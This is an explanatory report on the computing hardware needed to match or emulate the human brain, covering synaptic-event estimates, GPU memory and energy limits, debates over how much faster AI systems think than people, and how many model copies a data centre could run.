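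The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* compares two levels of detail. One uses simple neurons like those in Knight and Nowotny's model. The other divides each neuron into five parts, tracks the flow of ions in each, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. With either model, a fruit fly's brain of about 140,000 neurons should fit on one modern GPU. A mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster, and a human brain would need one close in size to xAI's Colossus, which started with 100,000 H100s. These estimates assume that the links between chips are fast enough, which the report describes as doubtful. Neither model includes lasting changes to synapses, so the simulated brains couldn't form new memories.

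### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

Computer networks are poorly suited to the way neurons communicate. Feng and colleagues found that a typical message in their simulation would be only 357 bytes long and that each process would have to send spikes to about 19,000 others. A supercomputer's links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes, so sending short messages separately would use only about 4% of the links' capacity. The program therefore bundles messages going the same way. It can also send many of them early, because signals in the model take an average of 76 time steps to reach their destination.

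Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer handles this kind of communication. In the standard test, the computer generates a large random network of points joined by links, called edges. It then starts from one point and follows the edges outwards until it has found every point it can reach. The score is the number of edges it follows per second.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies this measure to the brain by treating each neuron as a point and each synapse as an edge. A spike that arrives at a synapse counts as following one edge:

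1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS

For the brain, traversed edges per second (TEPS) is the number of synaptic events per second, so using it avoids guessing how many FLOP each event is worth. In 2014, the fastest supercomputer by this measure reached 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> TEPS, slightly above the low end of the range for the brain and about 1/28 of the high end.

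The test's networks have about 32 edges per point, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 synapses by AI Impacts' count, including both incoming and outgoing ones. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little. It also assumes that a spike carries about as much information as a computer passes along when it follows an edge, and it leaves out communication inside neurons.

Brain simulations process far fewer events per second than the test would suggest. At seven spikes per second, the 2022 simulation's 47.8 trillion synapses produced about 335 trillion events per simulated second. Each simulated second took 65 seconds to run, so the simulation processed about 5 trillion events per second, less than a quarter of the 2014 test record. Unlike the test, a simulation must deliver every spike after the right delay, update all the neurons, and synchronize thousands of chips.

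That speed comes to about 370 million events per second per GPU, close to the 450 million that Knight and Nowotny achieved on a single V100. At 400 million per chip, processing 10<sup>14</sup> events per second would take 250,000 GPUs. One such GPU can therefore process the events from about 340,000 average neurons that fire once a second. This estimate is based on measured simulations, and it is far below the 11 billion neurons that a V100's peak arithmetic suggests. Newer chips should do better because they have more bandwidth.

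### Why simulating a neuron costs more than doing its work

Simulating how a neuron works can take much more computation than doing the neuron's useful work, and the same is true of chips. By Carlsmith's figures, simulating one V100 transistor by transistor would take about 200,000 V100s, even though a single V100 can do the same useful work.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares two ways a laptop could multiply two numbers. It can multiply them directly in a few clock ticks. It could also simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, which would be orders of magnitude slower.

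His other example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 with a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate the console perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Less exact programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s, though some games needed special fixes. Another program simulates every transistor of very old games, and in 2011 the fastest computers couldn't use it to run even *Pong* (1972) at full speed.

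Nobody knows which parts of a neuron's behaviour a program can leave out, so we can't say how much this matters for the brain. Programmers could find out what the console's parts were for because engineers had designed it. Brain simulations may also leave out work that a brain needs to do, such as learning. Knight and Nowotny cite earlier reports that adding a learning rule slowed simulations by a factor of about six in the best case on SpiNNaker, and by a factor of less than ten in another study. Doing a brain's work could therefore take more computation than today's simulations use.

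### Would one gaming GPU be enough?

Byrnes thinks the useful work needs very little hardware. He gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC from January 2023 with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human speed. By AGI he means an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people already know how to build one and have spent a few years making it efficient. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for a less demanding kind of AGI was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, thousands of times what an RTX 4090 can do.

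For arithmetic, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of synaptic events. He considers 10<sup>14</sup> synapses much more likely than 10<sup>15</sup>, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> events per second, and he allows one FLOP per event. He thinks a program that did the same work without imitating neurons could need perhaps 100 times fewer FLOPs, though he says he can't justify this number. He therefore considers 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s.

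Storing 10<sup>14</sup> synapses at one byte each would take about 4,200 such cards, which have 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes argues that a program doesn't need to store the synapses, only what the brain has learned, which he put at 10<sup>11</sup> bits or less, or about 10 gigabytes. That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He reached this figure by comparing the brain to GPT-3, a language model from 2020:

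- GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which he thinks would fit into about 100 gigabytes with little loss.
- He guesses that it knows 100 times as much as any person about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on, which leaves about 1 gigabyte for a person.
- He estimates that about a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes.

As a check, Byrnes calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes. He thinks that rate is, if anything, too high. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes about 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires so much reading, because people often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that most of their knowledge is inactive at any moment.

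A brain might need many more synapses than the number of bits of information it stores, because each synapse both stores information and uses it. If a thousand different calculations depend on one fact, the brain may need a synapse for each one. In the visual cortex, for example, each small region has to learn to detect edges in its own part of the image, while a program can store the method once and apply it to the whole image.

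In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone would take about 3 gigabytes. He did not change his probabilities. However, 100 gigabytes would fill more than four RTX 4090s, and one card could read that much only about ten times a second. If the true figure is near the new limit, a single card would be enough only if the program could fetch most of its knowledge from slower storage.

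He also conceded that he had confused how much a brain knows with how much it can store. A learner may need spare capacity to track many possible explanations until the evidence favours one. Byrnes guesses that this spare capacity matters for less than 1% of synaptic events, so a program could mostly work from a smaller, compressed store.

### The objection from sparse wiring

A commenter on the post accepted 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events per second but argued that one RTX 4090 can't process them. GPUs reach their peak rates only when they multiply dense matrices, which have a number for every possible connection between two groups of neurons. The brain's wiring is sparse, meaning most of these connections don't exist. Knight and Nowotny's model has 77,169 neurons, which could form 6 billion pairs, but only 300 million synapses, so at most one pair in 20 is connected. In the whole brain,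 fewer than one pair in 70 million is connected.

A program can divide the brain into small groups of neurons and use a dense matrix wherever two groups have many connections. The commenter estimated that even within small areas of the cortex, at least nine in ten entries would be zero. The matrices would then contain 10<sup>15</sup> numbers to represent 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Going through them all 100 times a second would take 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. This would require about 1,200 RTX 4090s at the rate Byrnes uses, or 100 at the highest rate the commenter gives for low-precision numbers.

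The program could skip the zeros and read only the synapses where spikes arrive. But it would then use each weight only once each time it fetched it from memory, so memory bandwidth would limit its speed. At one byte per event, 10<sup>14</sup> events per second require 10<sup>14</sup> bytes per second, the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. A chip that runs a language model for many users can avoid this problem by applying each weight to many texts, but a single brain has only one stream of input.

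Both of these estimates leave out storage. A hundred RTX 4090s have 2.4 terabytes of memory, enough for about one in 42 of the brain's synapses. Another commenter, a computer engineer, estimated the hardware needed to simulate 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updating every connection a thousand times a second. By his figures, 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but storing the 68 terabytes of weights would take 850.

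Byrnes replied that a program needn't copy the brain's wiring, in which case the number of synapses doesn't matter. The first commenter answered that compact storage requires extra computation. For instance, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in little space, but it must use all its parameters to compute a single point. A large table takes more space but lets a program look up the point in a few steps. If the brain uses many synapses to save computation, a program that stores the brain's knowledge in 10 gigabytes could need much more than 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

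To test this, Byrnes compared GPT-3 with the parts of the cortex that handle language and similar knowledge. If those parts do a tenth of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, they use 3 trillion FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for one thought. He estimated that GPT-3 uses a tenth as much, 300 billion FLOP, for something vaguely comparable. The commenter estimated 800 billion for GPT-3 and 300 billion to 3 trillion for the brain, and considered the two about equal. Neither comparison is evidence that the brain saves much arithmetic by using so many synapses. But this conclusion depends on treating GPT-3's output as equal to 0.3 seconds of human thought. The commenter also noted that the brain learns language from far less text.

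A third commenter objected that Byrnes assumes what he needs to prove. Byrnes's estimate of 10 gigabytes works only if a language model from 2022 already stores everything that human-level language ability requires, and the hardest part of the question is how much storage that ability takes.

Sparse wiring is therefore a strong objection to running a copy of a brain on a gaming PC, but it doesn't rule out a different program that does the same tasks. Byrnes's case depends on such a program existing. The first doubt he lists is that researchers may miss an important principle the brain uses to save computation, and make up for it with far more hardware.

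### Energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 can draw 700. Whether the chip uses more energy than the brain for the same arithmetic depends on how much arithmetic the brain is estimated to do. At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s per brain, an H100 running at its peak uses about 7 watts per brain, a third of what the brain uses. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s it uses about 700 watts, or 35 times as much as the brain, and at 10<sup>17</sup> matching one brain would take a hundred H100s and 70 kilowatts. Storing 10<sup>14</sup> synapses at one byte each would take even more chips, 1,250 H100s, which could draw up to 875 kilowatts.

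We can also compare the energy used per synaptic event. If the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> events per second, its 20 watts work out to 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per event, which includes the energy for everything else the brain does. The other figures in this table come from Knight and Nowotny.

| System | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 5.9 million picojoules |
| Cluster of ordinary processors | 4.4 million picojoules |
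| V100 | 470,000 picojoules |
| Jetson TX2, a small GPU for robots | 300,000 picojoules |
| Loihi and TrueNorth, digital chips designed to imitate neurons | 20 picojoules |
| Dynapse, an analogue chip designed to imitate neurons | 0.1 picojoules |
| Human brain, at 10<sup>14</sup> events per second | 0.2 picojoules |

By this measure, the V100 used more than two million times as much energy as the brain. Knight and Nowotny couldn't measure its consumption at the socket, so they estimated it from the chip's power meter and from measurements of a computer with an older GPU. Their estimate covers the whole computer, which draws about 100 watts even when idle.

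The figures for the special chips come from tasks that suit them, and most of these chips can't handle as many connections per neuron as the cortex model has. SpiNNaker, for example, used 20,000 to 110,000 picojoules per event in earlier tests but 50 to 300 times as much with the cortex model, according to *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*.

The V100 uses 470,000 picojoules per event, so simulating 10<sup>14</sup> events per second would take 47 megawatts. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex*, from 2014, cites an estimate of about 10 gigawatts for simulating a human cortex in real time on the supercomputers then in use. That is about 200 times as much power.

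Byrnes doubts that energy would limit an AGI that does the brain's work without simulating neurons. Even if it used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same price, electricity for the 47-megawatt simulation would cost $4,700 an hour.

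## Do AI systems think faster because chips run faster than neurons?

A modern chip's clock completes more than a billion cycles per second, while even a busy neuron fires only about a hundred times per second. Many people conclude that a machine that could think like a person would think thousands or millions of times faster. This claim is about serial speed, the number of steps completed per second when each step depends on the one before, and we can't determine whether it's true from a chip's total arithmetic alone.

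### From a million times faster to ten thousand

In 2008, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that physics allows a brain that runs a million times as fast as ours and does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom put the firing rate of neurons at about 200 times a second at most and a processor's clock speed at 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as fast.

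Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more cautious figure in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Transistors, they write, can switch billions of times a second, while an unusually fast neuron spikes a hundred times. They allow 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one spike:

10<sup>9</sup> switches per second ÷ (100 spikes per second × 1,000 operations per spike) = 10,000

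Human-quality thinking could therefore run 10,000 times faster on existing hardware, or 1,000 times faster using Luo's maximum firing rate of about 1,000 spikes per second.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the 1,000 operations in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They start with a circuit that stores which neurons are firing at one moment and uses fixed wiring to compute which will fire next. It would run as fast as its transistors can switch, but real spikes vary in more ways than on or off. They therefore suppose that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state and change 1,000 times in a row for every spike, for example because 999 interactions along the way affect its strength. They consider this generous. It leaves out deciding whether the neuron fires, but they would be surprised if that took well over a thousand more sequential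 steps. They are describing what physics permits, and they don't claim that today's AI systems think 10,000 times faster than people.

### A limit of 50 tokens per second

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) argues that a GPU does nothing useful in a single clock tick. On an A100, fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the larger memory on the chip. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 ticks, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks.

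A language model has to do many of these multiplications in sequence. Erdil assumes about 100 layers with two multiplications each:

100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

This assumes that each layer relates the token to earlier ones while doing its other work, which some designs allow. Otherwise, the number of steps roughly doubles and the speed falls to about 25 tokens per second. Erdil thought this limit explained why nobody was offering language models at much higher speeds.

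He prefers to compare throughput. A forward pass of a leading model took 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP when he wrote, so a brain doing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would have enough capacity for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He would accept that AI had become faster than humanity if all AI systems together did far more than 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, the combined total for 8 billion brains.

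### Speeds in 2026

Specialised chips passed Erdil's limit within months. Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, reported that the chipmaker Cerebras was running the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 450 tokens per second and the 8-billion-parameter version at 1,800. A demonstration he tried answered at 1,833 tokens per second.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a service that runs its model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. The testing firm Artificial Analysis confirmed that Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. VentureBeat (2026) reports that this was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based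 cloud service and 23 times the median.

The fastest figure comes from Taalas, a Canadian startup that builds the parameters of a single model into a chip's circuits. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas's founder, Bajic, reports 17,000 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For the same model, The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras and about 600 for Groq, another maker of specialised chips.

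| Model | Parameters | Hardware or service | Tokens per second for one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Median cloud service | 43 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Fastest GPU service | 146 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not public | OpenAI's standard service | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not public | Cerebras | Up to 750 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not public | Google's own service | 181 |
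| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | H200 | 233 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Groq | 600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Cerebras | 2,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | 17,000 |

The Gemini figure is also from Artificial Analysis, and Cerebras cites it as the fastest among the model builders' own services. The H200 figure follows from Taalas's claim, reported in SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), that its chip is 73 times as fast as the H200. Taalas measured its chip's speed itself, but it also put a demonstration online. Willison (2026) writes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that he decided not to post a video of the demonstration because the answers appeared so quickly that the video would have looked like a screenshot.

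Erdil's 50 tokens per second is still close to what many people get from a large model, but it isn't a limit. He wrongly assumed that each multiplication has to take 100 microseconds. An operator who cares more about speed than utilisation can run shorter multiplications that leave most of the arithmetic units idle. At Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second. Operators can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check in one pass, so a pass can yield more than one token.

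Memory bandwidth better explains the speed of a single GPU. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama takes up 16 gigabytes. An H200 needs 3.3 milliseconds to read that much, which it must do for each token, so it can produce at most about 300 tokens per second, not far above the 233 in the table. The specialised chips avoid this delay by keeping the parameters in memory next to their arithmetic units. The Cerebras chip, which is 57 times as large as an H100, has 44 gigabytes of this memory. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 would fill the memory of about a dozen Cerebras chips.

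Taalas goes further by merging memory and arithmetic. Its chip, the HC1, has about 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, and takes 59 microseconds per token when running Llama 3.1 8B. That model has 32 layers, so each layer takes less than two microseconds, a hundredth of what Erdil assumed. Taalas stores the parameters in three or six bits, which reduces quality to some extent. The model is also small and dates from July 2024. A second chip, the HC2, is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters, so a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need around 50 HC2 chips.

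Erdil was still right that clock speed is a poor guide to a language model's speed. A 1-gigahertz clock would tick 59,000 times in the 59 microseconds the HC1 takes to produce a token.

### How fast is a person, in tokens?

Adults read English at about 240 words per minute, which is about 5.3 tokens per second at three quarters of a word per token. They speak at about 150 words per minute (3.3 tokens per second) and type at about 50 (1.1 tokens per second). A rate of 50 tokens per second is more than nine times human reading speed, although Erdil described it as not far from that speed.

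| Tokens per second | Compared with reading | Compared with speaking | Compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (GPT-5.6 Sol, standard) | 10 times | 16 times | 49 times |
| 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras) | 140 times | 225 times | 675 times |
| 17,000 (Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas) | 3,200 times | 5,100 times | 15,000 times |

Only the small model on the Taalas chip produces text more than 10,000 times as fast as a person, and only when the person is typing, which is limited by finger speed. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell puts human thought at about 9 tokens per second, but doesn't explain how he got this number. By his estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol running at its standard speed is 6 times as fast as human thought, and on Cerebras it is about 80 times as fast.

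All of these comparisons treat a token as a unit of thought, but people also think without words, as a tennis player does when returning a serve. Comparing FLOP/s instead puts the brain ahead, at least by Carlsmith's middle estimate. The Taalas chip running Llama writes thousands of times faster than a person speaks, but at two FLOP per parameter per token, its 17,000 tokens per second take about 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, roughly a quarter of that estimate.

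Many models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the speed at which they produce tokens overstates how fast they answer. Cerebras compared how long Kimi K2.6 took to read 10,000 tokens, reason about them and write a 500-token answer. Moonshot's own service took 163.7 seconds, or about three tokens of answer per second, which is roughly as fast as a person speaks, although the model was producing tokens much faster than that. On Cerebras it took 5.6 seconds, or 89 tokens of answer per second. At 981 tokens per second, the model could produce about 5,500 tokens in that time, so up to 5,000 may have been reasoning.

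Comparisons of thinking speed also need to account for the quality of the output. In the comments on his post, Erdil pointed out that a program can produce random tokens almost instantly, and that better models tend to be slower. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5, but he would call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any task that requires real thought. A commenter, Max H, calculated that 50 tokens per second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what an average developer writes, but he admitted that models at the time could write little beyond routine code.

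Another commenter suggested comparing how long people and AI systems take on the hardest tasks that both can do. He thought that language models in 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people by this measure. The ratio could fall if AI systems have to search through many possibilities to solve harder tasks. Chess programs went through such a stage. Around 1997, IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Erdil argued that programs on ordinary computers at the time could play as well as top humans only if they had far more time. His critics doubted that even this would have been enough, because strong human players searched more selectively and would also have made better use of extra time.

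### Steps in a row or transistors in total?

None of these speeds refutes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about what hardware could do. After one critic called their passage an "egregious error" and another called it "utterly false", the AI safety researcher Max Harms asked online in 2025 what was wrong with it.

The dispute was partly about what the 1,000 operations are. One participant took them to be the switching of individual transistors and thought the true number might be in the billions. He noted that even at one FLOP per synaptic event, a neuron with 1,000 synapses takes 1,000 FLOP per second, and each FLOP involves many transistors. Another participant, Max H, replied that the 1,000 must refer to steps in a row, since transistors that switch at the same moment take no extra time. He read "transistor operations" as clock ticks, and the explanation on the book's website supports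 that reading.

Counted this way, 1,000 ticks is a reasonable number for a simple neuron. Max H estimated that a multiplication takes about eight ticks. Given enough circuits, a neuron with 7,000 inputs could do all of its multiplications at once, then add the products in pairs, reaching a single sum after 13 rounds. If each round also takes eight ticks, the whole calculation takes 112. More detailed models take longer. The Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 120 FLOP to simulate each tenth of a millisecond. If those operations had to run one after another, they would take 960 ticks, or about a microsecond at 1 gigahertz, and the simulated neuron would be about a hundred times as fast as a real one. The book's figure of 10,000 therefore depends on how much of a neuron's detail matters, just as estimates of the brain's total computation do.

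The hardware needed for this speed depends on the number of transistors. Max H put a 16-bit multiplier at about 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each, or 20,000 transistors. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each with its own multiplier, would need 20 million transistors. A chip with as many transistors as an H100 could hold 4,000 such neurons, so a brain would take more than 21 million chips. After Max H's reply, the participant who had objected to the figure of 1,000 accepted that a large cluster of chips might think far faster than a person, but noted that the rough match between one GPU and one brain no longer applies to such a machine.

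### An example with 7,000 neurons

Another participant tried to work out how long a chip needs to compute one step of a brain's activity. He imagined 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, and treated one round of spikes as multiplying two matrices of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers, which takes about 700 billion FLOP. He estimated that an H100 needs a millisecond, or a million clock ticks, for this step, while the neurons take a hundredth of a second.

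A reply pointed out the mistake. The strengths of the connections form a matrix, but the neurons' activity is only a list of 7,000 numbers. Multiplying the matrix by the list takes far less work:

7,000 × 7,000 = 49 million multiply-adds, or 98 million FLOP

The larger figure is the work for 7,000 copies of the group, each with its own activity. An H100 could do the arithmetic for one copy in a tenth of a microsecond at its peak rate. But the 49 million weights take up 98 megabytes at two bytes each, and reading them from memory takes about 30 microseconds. That is about 50,000 clock ticks, far more than the 1,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares allow. The chip is still about 340 times faster than the neurons, which take 10 milliseconds per step at 100 spikes per second. It would be ten times faster even if it took one millisecond per step, as the mistaken estimate had it.

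This speed depends on leaving almost all of the chip's memory empty. An H100 can hold 40 billion weights of this size, enough for 5.7 million neurons with 7,000 synapses each. Reading all the weights takes 24 milliseconds, so a full chip runs at less than half the speed of the neurons. Running the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex 340 times faster would take about 2.3 million H100s with 7,000 neurons each, even if signals between the chips took no time. A program that skips silent neurons would read fewer weights. Existing simulations are much slower, partly because they do more than one multiplication per step.

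### Does power density measure speed?

Max H also defended the book's argument by comparing how much power chips and brains use per unit of volume. He had done the calculation in the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A fast processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the active part is a millimetre thick. He put the brain at 10 watts in 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. The ratio is 100,000, though he gave it as about 10,000 in the 2025 discussion.

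Chip designers often use extra power to raise the clock speed. Max H therefore expects that once chips can run whatever the brain computes, they will be able to run it orders of magnitude faster than the brain does. He thinks evolution left the brain running far below the speed that physics allows, while chips are already close to their limits.

After reading Max H's comment, the critic who had called the book's claim "utterly false" withdrew the objection and called the book's argument "directionally correct". The critic had never doubted that AI could run quite a bit faster than people, and had objected only to using a comparison of transistors with neurons to show it.

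But a chip can also use more power per cubic centimetre because it wastes more energy. In Knight and Nowotny's simulation, a V100 used over two million times as much energy per synaptic event as a brain does. With 100,000 times the brain's power density, it would process only about a twentieth as many events per second in each cubic centimetre as the brain does. A program that did the same work without imitating neurons might narrow the gap. Converting a ratio of power densities into a ratio of speeds requires knowing how much energy each step takes. Counting sequential steps supports the book's claim better because it measures time directly.

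Another participant in the discussion argued that the brain is slow in order to save energy. For a brain running on only 20 watts, the most efficient design is a very large memory that works slowly. A data centre with a large power supply isn't limited to that design.

### What dedicated hardware could do

In a comment on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips described the fastest design he could think of. Every parameter of a model would have its own multiply-add circuit, so none would have to wait. He calculated that at an H100's clock speed of 1.755 gigahertz, such a machine could run one to two million times as fast as a brain whose neurons work at 1 to 2 kilohertz.

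He estimated that this would take the silicon of about 310,000 H100s for a model with 175 billion parameters. He counted each multiply-add as one FLOP. If each counts as two, an H100 does about 270,000 multiply-adds per tick, so the machine would need the silicon of about 650,000 H100s. The HC1 uses fewer than seven transistors per parameter because it doesn't have a full multiplier for each parameter, but it is much slower than the machine he imagined.

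Erdil replied that signals would take too long to cross such a machine. With 10<sup>15</sup> multiply-add circuits, about as many as the highest common estimate of the brain's synapses, it would cover around two square kilometres. Light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, which would limit a single shared clock to 300 kilohertz, or 300 times the brain's 1 kilohertz. The engineer answered that a designer would divide the machine into thousands of chips, each with its own fast clock. Erdil pointed out that signals between the chips would still delay each token.

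The engineer's example can show how much distance matters. He assumed that a person takes 300 milliseconds to react and that the brain goes through about 187 steps in that time. If the machine needs ten ticks per step, it finishes in about 1.1 microseconds, some 280,000 times as fast. If the signal must also travel ten metres at the speed of light after each step, the total rises to 7.3 microseconds and the machine is only about 41,000 times as fast. This is still more than the book's 10,000, but the calculation leaves out the time to switch and convert signals along the way.

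Electrical signals in wires travel at more than half the speed of light, at least 1.5 million times as fast as spikes in the fastest nerve fibres, which travel at about 100 metres per second. But a data centre is much larger than a brain, so its signals have further to go. A spike takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain along a fast fibre, while a signal in a wire takes about 2 microseconds to cross a data centre 300 metres long, which is only about 750 times faster. The advantage is much larger for a model that fits on a few neighbouring chips.

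The engineer doubted that anyone would build his machine, because slower systems that share their circuits among many users earn more from the same silicon and electricity. Companies have started to pay for some extra speed, though. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in a deal reported at $20 billion, and AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas, according to SiliconANGLE. AMD (2026) also plans to combine its own GPUs, for throughput, with Cerebras chips, for fast token generation, in one system. A Taalas chip can run only the model it was made for, apart from small adjustments, and turning a new model into a chip takes about two months. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the same drawback of their imaginary hard-wired brain, which couldn't learn.

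## How many minds could a data centre run at once?

People estimate how many minds a data centre could run by dividing the hardware's FLOP/s either by an estimate of the human brain's FLOP/s, which gives a brain count, or by the FLOP/s that one copy of an AI model uses, which gives a copy count. The two results often differ by a factor of 30 or more for the same chips.

Suppose a data centre has 200,000 chips like the H100, each with a peak rate of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain, the chips' combined peak rate equals that of 200,000 brains. An estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s per brain raises the number to 20 million, and 10<sup>17</sup> lowers it to 2,000.

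A copy count needs three assumptions: how much arithmetic a token takes, how many tokens each copy produces per second, and what share of the chips' peak the program uses. With 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token, 10 tokens per second and 30% utilisation, the result is:

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 30% ÷ (10<sup>12</sup> FLOP × 10 per second) = 30 copies per chip

The same data centre could then run 6 million copies. Each copy uses 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, a hundredth of the middle estimate for a brain, and low utilisation cuts the chips' output to about a third. The two counts would agree if a brain did 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

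### Changing the assumptions

Common estimates put the speed of human thought at roughly ten tokens per second. Cannell's figure is 9, and the research organisation Epoch AI assumes 380 words per minute, or 8.4 tokens per second.

A figure of 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token corresponds to a model with 500 billion active parameters, which is probably too high for many current models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. On the other hand, 30% utilisation is optimistic for generating text. Epoch assumes 5% to 30%, and the price of running GPT-OSS-120B on an H100 suggested about 6%.

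| Assumption changed | Copies per chip | Copies on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6 million |
| 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token | 300 | 60 million |
| 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per token | 1.5 | 300,000 |
| 54 tokens per second, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.6 | 1.1 million |
| 6% utilisation | 6 | 1.2 million |
| 54 tokens per second and 6% utilisation | 1.1 | 220,000 |

The last row is close to the brain count of 200,000, but only by coincidence. Running each copy faster reduces the number of copies without reducing the total number of tokens, so a count of copies means little without the speed at which they run.

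### Why an extra copy costs so little

Each person needs a separate brain, but copies of a model can share one set of stored parameters. Each time the chip reads the parameters, it can use them for a whole batch of texts that it processes together. Each copy needs its own memory only for the text it is working on. For each token it processes, the model computes lists of numbers that it later uses to relate new tokens to that one. It stores these lists in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with the length of the text.

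*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities by the end of 2027, imagines a chip made for running models that year. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. The model's 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes at four bits each, and Dean reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for the caches. He calculates that 440 copies fit if each works on a text of 20,000 tokens, which implies 25 gigabytes per cache.

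To advance all 440 texts by one token, the chip must read the parameters once and every cache once:

5 terabytes + 440 × 25 gigabytes = 16 terabytes

Moving data at 720 terabytes per second, the chip can run 440 copies of the model at 45 tokens per second each, or 19,800 tokens per second in total. A single copy on the same chip would run at about 143 tokens per second. Running 440 copies therefore slows each one to about a third of that speed but increases the total output about 138-fold.

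An operator can also choose fewer, faster copies. Dean compares two ways of using 1,000 of these chips:

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per chip, 440 copies each | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
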